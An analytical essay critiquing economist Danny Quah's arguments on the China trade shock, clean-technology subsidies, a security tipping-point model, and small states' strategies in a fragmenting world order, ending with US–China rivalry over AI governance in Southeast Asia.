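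The chart also does not show how cheap Chinese goods were to begin with, because every line starts at 100. If Chinese goods arrive at half the price a factory charges and stay there, the factory can close without the index moving. By the end of 2003, American manufacturing had already lost about three million jobs since 2000, for several reasons.

David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson's 2013 paper *The China Syndrome* compared employment and wages in 722 American local labour markets between 1990 and 2007. Some of these markets had specialised in goods that China later exported in large quantities. The economists used Chinese sales to other rich countries to separate the growth of Chinese supply from changes in American demand. Places more exposed to Chinese competition lost more manufacturing jobs and had higher unemployment and lower wages. They attributed about a quarter of the fall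 in American manufacturing employment to this competition.

Quah plays these losses down. In slides he presented at the IMF in April 2024, he put them at 1.2 million manufacturing jobs between 1999 and 2011, and compared this with the 1.1 million jobs Americans lost in an average month of 2016. The comparison is weak, because most people who lose a job in normal times soon find another, and many in the places hit by Chinese competition did not. A better point on the same slides is that imports from China rose 21 percent between 2011 and 2015 while American manufacturing added 740,000 jobs.

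In *Correlating Economic and National Security Under Intensifying Great Power Rivalry*, Quah (2025) also cites estimates that new service jobs outnumbered the factory jobs lost before 2010. He then asks why Washington is so sure that trade with China did harm, and offers prices as his "conjecture". So he is mainly explaining a perception, but he has no survey evidence on what workers perceive. Later work by Autor and his colleagues found that places more exposed to Chinese imports moved politically to the right, which suggests that import quantities predict the politics too. Quah himself wavers on quantity, ending *It's not quantity, inequality, or the trade deficit. It's price* (Quah, 2024) by saying that he does not rule it out and means only that price matters whatever quantity does.

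The two measures may largely capture the same event, because a surge in Chinese supply lowers prices and raises imports together. One could separate them by checking whether hostility to trade is greatest in the industries where Chinese prices fell most, even where few imports arrived. Canada does not fit the price explanation well, because its goods had risen in price as fast as American ones. Trump still put 25 percent tariffs on many Canadian goods in March 2025, citing drugs and migration.

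Japan is a better example, because Americans accused it of taking their jobs in the 1980s even though it was a democracy and an ally. Quah warns that Vietnam, India and Mexico, which hope to replace Chinese suppliers, could face the same accusation. But the United States never tried to cut Japan off from advanced technology, as it has tried to do with China, so cheap imports alone cannot explain the chip controls.

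### Can a tariff protect an industry?

In *Pricing the China Shock*, Quah (2025) went on to argue that protecting an industry can hurt it. His formula is *w* = *p* × *θ*, where *w* is the wage, *p* is the price of the product and *θ* is the number of units each worker produces. Suppose a worker in an industry open to trade produces 2 units that sell for 10 each, and earns 20. A worker in a protected industry produces 1 unit, which has to sell for 20 to pay the same wage. If Chinese competition cuts the open industry's price to 8, its wage falls to 16. Its workers then look for jobs in the protected industry until the wage and price there also fall to 16.

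The arithmetic is right, but it does not show that anyone is poorer. Prices and the wage have both fallen by a fifth, so the wage buys as much as before. Workers lose only if they also buy something whose price has not fallen. If they can make that product, they can move into that industry and keep wages up. The argument also depends on workers moving easily between industries. Autor, Dorn and Hanson found that particular places suffered lasting damage, partly because workers did not move easily.

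### China's technological rise

Quah thinks part of the shock was surprise. He quotes a *Time* special issue from around 2000 that predicted China could not become an industrial giant in the 21st century. China's share of world manufacturing then rose from under 10 percent in 2004 to 28 percent in 2020. He also cites a finding by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank that counts research papers on important technologies, that China led in 57 of 64 fields by 2023. It had led in only three between 2003 and 2007, according to Information Age's *China now leads 90pc of critical tech research*. ASPI's latest count, published in its magazine The Strategist, covers 2021 to 2025 and puts China first in 69 of 74 fields.

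ASPI counts the most-cited tenth of papers in each field, which measures research rather than what a country can build today. For example, Capital Brief's *China dominates in technology research as ASPI urges governments to partner* lists generative AI among the fields where China leads, yet Chinese models still trail American ones by months. In electric vehicles (EVs), batteries and solar panels, China leads in manufacturing as well as research.

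### Electric cars, solar panels and competing subsidies

American and European governments say China built its EV and solar industries with subsidies that break WTO rules. In *China's Rise*, Quah sets aside whether they are right and asks how they should respond. They could ban the goods, put tariffs on them, or subsidise their own manufacturers. Bans and tariffs reduce the world's supply of clean technology unless American and European factories quickly make up the difference, and tariffs also raise prices for domestic buyers. Subsidies increase the supply, so China, the US and the EU would cut emissions faster even though each was only trying to beat the others. This is Quah's main example of inadvertent cooperation, in which all sides benefit even though each acts only for itself and without any agreement.

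The economic case for subsidizing EVs rests on the benefit to people who don't buy them. Suppose an EV costs $30,000 to make, a buyer would pay $28,000, and cleaner air and lower emissions are worth $4,000 to everyone else. Without a subsidy, nobody makes the car, although it is worth $2,000 more than it costs. A $2,000 subsidy is enough to get it made, and larger subsidies can do good up to $4,000. But if competition between governments pushes the subsidy to $10,000, it will pay for a car that the buyer values at only $20,000, leaving the world $6,000 worse off. Quah does not propose a limit on this competition.

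He also writes that the US and EU should be indifferent between subsidies and other kinds of retaliation. A finance minister would disagree, since tariffs raise money and subsidies cost it. Quah admits that the great powers will not adopt subsidies on their own, and wants other countries to persuade them. The US has since moved away from subsidies, keeping its 100 percent tariff on Chinese EVs and ending its tax credit for electric car buyers in September 2025.

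The EU chose tariffs too, starting with provisional rates of 17.4 to 38.1 percent, according to CSIS's *The Chinese EV Dilemma* (2024). Supporters of such tariffs say that China has built more factories than it needs and is pushing the surplus onto other countries. Quah (2024), in *EV Overcapacity*, answers that every successful export industry makes more than its home market buys. He would look instead for dumping, or selling abroad for less than at home, and notes that Chinese EVs are cheaper in China than in Europe or America. China exported only 14 percent of the EVs it made, and he says its government subsidised buyers, who could choose a Tesla as easily as a Chinese BYD. He grants that China breaks WTO rules, but counts 49 disputes against it and 171 against the US. (A dispute is only a complaint, and China joined six years after the US.)

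The Wire China's *The Problem With “Overcapacity” in China’s Automotive Industry* (2024) likewise argues that narrow definitions and poor measurement have confused the debate. But Quah's own argument has flaws. He attributes China's low prices to the Balassa–Samuelson effect, the tendency for prices to be lower in poorer countries. That effect mainly applies to things that can't be shipped, such as haircuts. A likelier cause is the price war among Chinese carmakers, which state media blamed on an "over-supply of cars", according to The Diplomat's *China’s EV Overcapacity Is Inevitable* (2024). Oversupply can make cars cheap within China, so the absence of dumping does not rule out overcapacity.

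China supported EV producers as well as buyers. In 2024, a European Commission investigation found that producers had received cheap loans, land and batteries. For several years before 2019, China also limited its buyer subsidies to cars with batteries from an approved list, which left out the main foreign suppliers. Quah's claim that Chinese-made EVs were 2 percent of all new cars sold in America must be a mistake, because that would be about 300,000 cars a year, far more than China exported there.

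Quah's argument is stronger for poor countries, where 70 percent of humanity lives. They need a great deal of new energy and cannot afford expensive substitutes for fossil fuels, so he sees no prospect of their having too many solar panels.

The remaining concern is dependence. A country that stops making batteries and solar panels has to rely on China for them, and a supplier can exploit that position, as China did with its rare earth licences in 2025. Solar panels carry less risk than rare earths or imported gas, because installed panels keep working if deliveries stop. Subsidies reduce dependence more than free trade does because they keep factories open outside China, but taxpayers may have to fund them indefinitely if Chinese goods stay cheaper.

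### A letter to the next president

In September 2024 the magazine *Foreign Policy* asked nine thinkers to write to the next American president. In *Why America Should Drop Its Obsession With Being No. 1*, Quah (2024) wrote that "absolutely nothing" would happen to Americans' way of life and system of government if their country became number two. He advised the president to look after the poorer half of the population, which he described as barely better off than decades earlier, and to pursue America's self-interest without joining every global project. The advice on poorer Americans follows from his account of prices, because people have less reason to oppose trade if the government compensates them for their losses.

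Mahbubani, in *China’s ‘wiser’ long-term strategy paves way to No 1 world power*, agreed that Americans would wake up and drink their coffee as before. That is probably true of a change in GDP rankings. But a country would notice losing the benefits of leadership in Quah's market for world order, where the leading suppliers receive tribute in prestige and alliances, and the one that provides the reserve currency can borrow cheaply.

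The letter also presents the South China Sea as a model of inadvertent cooperation, where rival claimants "were able to come together with a collective agreement". The agreement they had was a non-binding declaration from 2002. In 2024, Chinese and Philippine ships were colliding, and the claimants were still negotiating a full code of conduct.

### The security tipping point

Quah once asked at an American conference why electric vehicles were a matter of national security. Two Americans answered "Tanks", meaning that the country with the best car technology would build the best military vehicles. By that reasoning, almost any industry can be a security matter. His February 2025 paper, *Correlating Economic and National Security*, models when security concerns come to dominate economic policy.

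In the model, a government divides a fixed budget between two kinds of policy, both of which improve security. Industry-enabling policies, such as subsidies for technology with civilian and military uses, also help the economy. Industry-disrupting policies, such as import tariffs that fund weapons or bans on foreign investment, harm it. The government maximises (1 − *λ*)*y* + *λS*, where *y* is economic performance, *S* is security, and *λ* is the weight it gives security, from 0 to 1.

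When *λ* is low, the whole budget goes to enabling policies, and a small rise in concern changes nothing. Quah argues that once *λ* passes a threshold, disrupting policies jump from zero to a substantial level.

The paper gives no numerical example, but a simple one illustrates the idea. Suppose a government can move none, half or all of its budget from subsidies to trade barriers. The economy then scores 10, 4 or 2, and security scores 0, 5 or 8. Moving nothing is best when *λ* is below 0.5, moving everything is best when it is above 0.5, and moving half is never best. If a small state could calm a great power just enough to lower *λ* from 0.51 to 0.49, the great power would reverse its whole policy, which is why Quah thinks small nudges can have large effects.

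The shift is sudden only if splitting the budget between the economy and security works poorly. Suppose that spending none, half or all of the budget on security gives scores of 10, 6 or 2 for the economy and 0, 6 or 8 for security. The government then moves half its budget to security when *λ* reaches 0.4 and the rest at about 0.67. If it could divide the budget more finely, the shift would be gradual and a small push would have little effect. Quah's assumptions do imply a range in which rising concern has no effect, but beyond that range the shift could be either sudden or gradual.

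He then supposes that each great power matches the other's level of concern, so that once one crosses the threshold, both do, and they end up in an epic fail. The model assumes this matching rather than deriving it, because in the model neither side's security depends on what the other does. If the powers do only match each other, two calm powers would stay calm, so one successful nudge could last, whereas in the chip game the temptation to restrict returns every time.

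Quah labels the paper preliminary and incomplete, and the case studies are little more than headings. His conference slides from January 2025, Quah (2025), in *Correlating Economic and National Security Under Great Power Rivalry*, give more detail. They suggest that the US used disrupting policies against Japan even when it had little reason for security concern. They also list three foreign takeovers that ran into American security objections:

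- Biden blocked Nippon Steel's purchase of US Steel in January 2025. Trump allowed it that June, with conditions.
- Trump blocked a bid by Broadcom, then based in Singapore, for the American chip designer Qualcomm. This happened in 2018, though the slides say 2008.
- Dubai Ports World won approval to run American ports in 2006, but sold them after Congress objected.

These cases suggest that politicians sometimes use security as cover for other aims. If anything, they count against the tipping point, because in the model a government with little security concern uses no disrupting policies. Quah could reply that concern was higher than it looked, but without a separate measure of *λ* he could say the same of any case.

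The statistics come from a database of 24,000 industrial policy measures. Governments announced subsidies worth $1.72 trillion in 2024. They gave national security or geopolitics as a reason for $102 billion, about 6 percent, compared with $318 billion for climate change and $545 billion for "strategic competitiveness". Security therefore looks like a minor motive, unless governments partly meant security when they cited competitiveness. Subsidies made up 89 percent of China's measures, 73 percent of the EU's and 46 percent of America's. The slides class subsidies as enabling, but a table in the paper classes them as disrupting, which contradicts the paper's own definitions.

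Totals for a single year cannot show whether trade barriers jump once American concern about China passes a threshold. A proper test would track both over time, perhaps measuring concern by how often official strategy documents name China as a threat. The chip controls of October 2022 look like such a jump. Quah quotes Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, saying in December 2023 that the US would deny "the entire country" this class of equipment. But AI was also advancing quickly in those years, so the controls may reflect a change in what chips could do as much as American concern passing a threshold.

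## Small states, AI and an order without a leading power, 2025–2026

On 2 April 2025 Donald Trump announced tariffs on nearly 200 nations. The list included allies, countries with US free trade agreements, and an uninhabited island group near Antarctica. Quah concluded that the US had turned against the whole trading system, not only against China.

Quah (2025) had already come close to that view two days earlier, in *Resilience through cooperation*. He argued that multilateralism, or cooperation among many states under common rules, had declined mainly because of free-riding and because its cost falls mostly on a few countries, rather than because of rivalry. A year later, in *The Rest of Us*, Quah (2026) argued that the order would be breaking up even without US–China rivalry, which only speeds up the process.

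### Why the US stopped paying

Quah starts with America's share of the world economy, which fell from about half at the end of the Second World War to around 30 percent in the 1970s and 26 percent today. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an open world order is worth 3 percent of world output, shared in proportion to each country's output, and costs its sponsor 1 percent of world output. A sponsor with half of world output would receive 1.5 percent, more than the cost, but a sponsor with 26 percent would receive only 0.78 percent, less than the cost.

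The dates do not fit well. These numbers imply that the US should have given up in the 1970s, when its share fell below a third. But it helped found the WTO in 1995, when its share was about a quarter, much as it is now.

Quah's second cause, populism at home, fits the timing better because anger over the China shock grew in the years before Trump's first election. Quah also cites the return of economic statecraft, meaning the use of tariffs, sanctions and similar tools for political ends. But this comes close to restating the rupture, since the tariffs are part of what he set out to explain.

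The breadth of the tariffs is weaker evidence than it looks. A week after announcing them, Trump suspended the higher rates for most countries and raised China's to 125 percent. Some of the later deals were also partly about China. Vietnam's deal doubles the tariff on goods from elsewhere that are shipped through the country, a rule aimed largely at Chinese exporters. In his slides *Inadvertent Cooperation in a G-minus world*, Quah (2025) lists alignment with American export controls among the terms for the Philippines.

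Eswar Prasad, an economist at Cornell, argues that geopolitics has overrun globalisation. Quah replies by repeating his earlier point that the two move together, and adds that which one causes the other "does not seem critical". But his own argument depends on which is the cause, because the same paper concludes that economic forces are driving the breakdown and would do so even without great power competition. The paper offers no test that could separate the effects of economic forces from those of great power competition.

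Quah borrows more from Adam Posen, who heads the Peterson Institute for International Economics. Posen compares the postwar US to an insurer that provided security, open shipping routes and financial stability. In return, other countries gave it capital, talent and deference as premiums. He says the US now extracts profit from those countries.

Quah uses this to amend hegemonic stability theory, the economic historian Charles Kindleberger's idea that the world is safest when one dominant power looks after it. The theory assumes that the dominant power has goodwill. Quah argues that this goodwill depends on what the leader gains and loses, so any leader will withdraw it once leading is no longer in its interest. He expects middle powers to do the same. When the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, proposed in January 2026 that a coalition of middle powers sustain the rules, Quah called the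 idea "a poor man's substitute" for the old arrangement.

### An order minus one

Others had already proposed names for a world no longer led by the United States. The political scientist Ian Bremmer calls it G-Zero, because no country or group can drive a global agenda. Amitav Acharya, a scholar of international relations, expects a "G-Plus" world, in which regional bodies, companies and social movements join governments in managing world affairs. Quah objects that Bremmer describes only the absence of a leader, while Acharya assumes that new actors will replace the old one. Quah uses his own term, G-minus, to ask what still works when one major power leaves the system or starts to undermine it.

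Quah argues that most world trade does not involve the US. In 2024 the US accounted for 11 percent of world trade, and the rest of the world traded eight times as much with itself as with the US. Some countries are much more exposed than these averages suggest. Quah (2026) notes in *A Cooperative Advantage* that Vietnam was sending a third of its goods exports to the US. Trade shares also leave out the dollar, the American navy and the chips that train AI models, which are harder to replace than export customers.

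By July, Quah had redefined the term. *Redesigning International Order for a G-Minus World* (Quah, 2026), published in *The Diplomat*, defined a G-minus world as one where every group that might lead lacks something essential. For example, China has factories but few allies, and the EU can write standards but cannot secure the system it regulates. Washington's return would end the G-minus world under the April definition but not under the July one.

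He also changed what he means by "hyper-multipolarity". In *The Rest of Us*, it means a world in which the gap in power between the strongest and weakest states has become insignificant. This is hard to believe when dozens of governments hurried to Washington in response to US tariffs, and it contradicts the paper's own warning about what a hostile hegemon can do. The July essay more plausibly describes power as split between domains, so that strength in one no longer brings authority in another.

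### Align, acquiesce or mitigate

Quah (2026) sets out three strategies for smaller states in *Third Nations Can Piece Together a Ruptured World Order*, published in East Asia Forum in March. They can align by taking a position on the line between two great powers, acquiesce by placating a power with awards, flattery or purchases, or mitigate by working with other states to remove the causes of the shocks. He distinguishes mitigation from adaptation, which only limits the damage, much as cutting emissions differs from building sea walls.

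The best choice for small states depends on how much they can influence the outcome. Alignment makes sense if the contest is zero-sum, and acquiescence makes sense if the great power rewards concessions, but Quah thinks neither condition holds. To show that concessions earn little, he compiled what governments offered the US after April 2025. The table combines his figures with the Philippine case from his slides.

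| Country | Tariff announced April 2025 | Tariff by October 2025 | Offered to the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 46% | 20% (40% on trans-shipped goods) | Easier access for large-engined cars |
| Indonesia | 32% | 19% | $34 billion of purchases |
| India | 26% | 50% | Talks on market access, aircraft and energy |
| South Korea | 25% | 15% | $350 billion of investment, $100 billion of energy purchases |
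| Japan | 24% | 15% | $550 billion of investment |
| Malaysia | 24% | 19% | $240 billion of purchases and investment |
| Philippines | 17% | 19% | No tariffs on American goods |

Quah concludes that the American response to concessions was "either zero or negative". Yet five of the seven countries ended with a lower tariff than the one first announced. His conclusion holds if the final tariffs are compared with those the countries faced before April or, for Vietnam, with the 10 to 15 percent it believed it had negotiated. A proper estimate of the effect of concessions would also need to include countries that offered none, and his does not. His case grew stronger in February 2026, when the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind these tariffs did not authorise them. Governments had therefore made large promises to escape tariffs that Washington had no right to impose under that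 law.

Quah's slides also sketch a formal model. A small state chooses a strategy *x* to maximise *U*(*x*; *R*₀, *R*₁) + *βV*(*R*′). *R*₀ and *R*₁ are the rules the two great powers set, and *U* is what the state gets today. *V* is the value of its future under next period's rules, *R*′, and *β* is the weight it gives that future. *R*′ contains only what both powers permit.

In the model as written, *x* affects only *U*, not the great powers' decisions or next period's rules. Mitigation can therefore make a small state better off today but cannot change a great power's behaviour, even though that is the whole purpose of mitigation. Quah would need to add a link from *x* to great-power behaviour and say how strong it is.

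### Coalitions of the willing

In practice, mitigation mostly means pathfinder multilateralism, in which a willing group cooperates under rules on a limited problem and lets others join. Quah's clearest example is the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). The American block on WTO appeals lets a country that loses a case stall the ruling by appealing to a court with no judges. MPIA members avoid this by agreeing in advance to send appeals to arbitrators and accept the result. Arbitrators ruled on the first such appeal in 2022, in a case about Colombian duties on European frozen fries.

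The arrangement began in 2020 with 16 members, and Quah now counts more than 60. This comparison overstates its growth, because the first figure counts the EU as one member and the second appears to count its 27 states separately. In *A Cooperative Advantage* he says only that membership has more than doubled. The US, which caused the problem, is not a member, so the arrangement cannot settle disputes with it.

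His second example is the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), a trade pact that the eleven remaining countries formed after Trump withdrew the US from its predecessor in 2017. Britain has since joined. Quah reports that Vietnam's trade with other members grew by nearly a third between 2019 and 2024, and Australia's by close to 30 percent. World goods trade grew by about as much in dollar terms, so these figures show that the pact survived without the US, but not that it raised trade.

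ASEAN, the third example, holds together states with very different governments because it decides by consensus and does not interfere in members' affairs. It also led the negotiation of the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP), a looser trade pact that includes China, Japan and Australia. But trade within ASEAN cannot replace outside markets. It equals 25 percent of members' combined GDP, while their trade with everyone else equals 80 to 90 percent. ASEAN also does not always keep the peace. Thailand and Cambodia fought in July 2025 and again in December. Malaysia hosted the July ceasefire talks as ASEAN's chair, but Trump had also threatened to withhold trade deals from both sides.

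These cases do not support Quah's dismissal of middle powers. The EU and Canada led the creation of the appeal arrangement, and China was a founding member. Japan, by far the largest economy left in the trans-Pacific pact, led its rescue. Small states did start the pact, which grew out of a 2005 agreement between Brunei, Chile, New Zealand and Singapore. Small states are more prominent in the Future of Investment and Trade Partnership, which was launched in September 2025 and now has 16 members, but it contains no binding commitments on market access.

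### Incentive without means?

In *Small states are the best bet for keeping world at peace*, an essay for the broadcaster CNA on 1 July, Quah (2026) argues that small states have the strongest reason to defend cooperation because they cannot survive alone. Singapore, unlike a great power, cannot patrol its own sea lanes or impose its own standards.

A state that badly needs order may still have no reason to pay for it. In the earlier example, an order that cost 1 percent of world output was worth 3 percent. A state with 1 percent of world output would gain 0.03 percent of world output from it. Suppose the state depends on trade so heavily that its gain is three times as large, or 0.09 percent. Twelve such states would together gain 1.08 percent, enough to cover the cost. But if twenty shared the cost, any one of them could drop out and still enjoy the benefit. Quah blames this free-riding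 for the decline of the old order, and small states are more prone to it than large ones.

Quah's best answer is to build institutions that can exclude those who don't contribute. The appeal arrangement applies only between its members, and only members of the trade pact get its lower tariffs. The July essay says every new institution should offer this kind of "visible benefit", such as faster customs treatment or shared stockpiles. Exclusion works for trade rules and courts, but not for global public goods such as safe shipping.

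The other obstacle is retaliation, as when the United States doubled its tariff on India for continuing to buy Russian oil. In the working paper *Asia's Evolving Development Landscape*, Quah (2026) admits that openly rejecting a major power's norms may bring punishment, and that becoming indispensable can make a small state a more tempting target. He suggests acquiescing for a time to gain room for longer-term changes. That is sensible, but hard to reconcile with his warning in May 2025 that the worst mistakes when facing a bully are to give in and to break ranks. Southeast Asian governments broke ranks almost at once, each bargaining with Washington separately.

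An editorial in the Bangladesh Post, drawing on the international relations scholar Evelyn Goh, calls the prospects for Asian rule-building without the US, or against its active opposition, "grim". In the CNA essay, Quah makes a more modest claim than some of his others, that small states "cannot dictate outcomes but they can alter the odds". His examples are Oman, which mediated nuclear talks between the US and Iran in 2025 and 2026, and Qatar, a key mediator of the later ceasefire. Oman's talks did not prevent the war that preceded the ceasefire. Both cases suggest that small states can help powers that want a deal but have little influence over those that don't.

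### What Quah says about AI

Quah mentions AI only in passing in this work. In September 2025 he wrote that the most powerful nations "cannot seem to agree" on climate, trade or how to regulate AI. In *The Rest of Us* he cites AI in arguing against scholars who want regional organisations to save multilateralism, because the countries that share an AI problem need not be neighbours. The July essay lists AI governance as one of several "modules", separate agreements that countries could join at different speeds and later connect. Quah also suggests that a state might work with one partner on renewable energy and another on AI standards.

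The module idea has the same free-riding problem. If a group of countries made developers test AI models for dangerous abilities, outsiders would share the added safety without bearing the cost. Members would need a benefit that outsiders lack, such as mutual certification, which Quah recommends in general terms. A model that passed the tests in one member country could then be sold in all of them.

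### Pax Silica or Shanghai

Southeast Asia now has rival AI offers from the United States and China. In December 2025, the US State Department launched Pax Silica, a non-binding declaration on cooperating to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals to chips and data centres. Singapore was among the first to sign. China had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, to be based in Shanghai, in July 2025. Quah's essays discuss neither initiative, so the use of his framework here is not his own.

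Neither body looks like pathfinder multilateralism. Pax Silica offers a visible benefit, since its members make much of the equipment that AI needs, but Washington chooses whom to invite. China presents its organization as open to all, but the organization would depend on China as heavily as Pax Silica depends on the United States. Speaking about Asia's order in general, Quah told an investors' conference that it would be "very difficult for us to buy into a China-led order", according to Top1000funds.com's *Future of Asia now ‘a more difficult story’ as multilateralism crumbles* (2025).

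Full alignment would mean buying everything from one side. Fulcrum, a Singapore-based site on Southeast Asian affairs, describes the US plan to export a "full stack" of AI technology as an attempt to lock other countries into American standards. Quah tells small states to refuse this kind of bundle, and they have some room to do so because neither side leads in every layer of the technology. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), which compares China with the G7 countries and their partners, finds that China dominates raw materials and connected devices and is ahead in energy. It finds that the G7 group dominates chips, cloud services and applications, and that the two sides are level in AI models.

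A Southeast Asian government could therefore run a Chinese model on American chips and access it through Chinese devices. It has least choice over the chips, because American export controls set the terms for buying the best ones. In Quah's model, the small state has to follow the rules that both powers permit. It can join both bodies as long as neither demands exclusivity, and the export control terms he lists for the Philippines are a step toward exclusivity.

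So far the region has stayed open to both powers. The Hudson Institute, an American think tank, notes that ASEAN welcomed China's Global AI Governance Initiative and also adopted a joint statement with the US on safe AI. This is closer to acquiescence than to mitigation, because it required little of ASEAN and changed neither power's plans. Mitigation would mean writing common terms for data centres or AI testing and asking both powers to accept them. The countries best placed to insist are probably those with something the powers need. Tran (2026) studies such "technological swing states" in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, but regards them as middle powers, which Quah expects to lose interest in upholding the rules.

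In September 2026, Axios reported that the US and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence" and set up a channel for AI incidents. The agreement followed a summit between the two, and there is no sign that a Third Nation proposed or brokered it. Like the trade truce of October 2025, it counts against the idea that rivals need outsiders to prompt them to cooperate. It also excludes other countries, even though an AI accident could easily affect them. They could set up their own incident channel and invite both powers to join, which would be a low-effort first test of whether a pathfinder group can work in AI.
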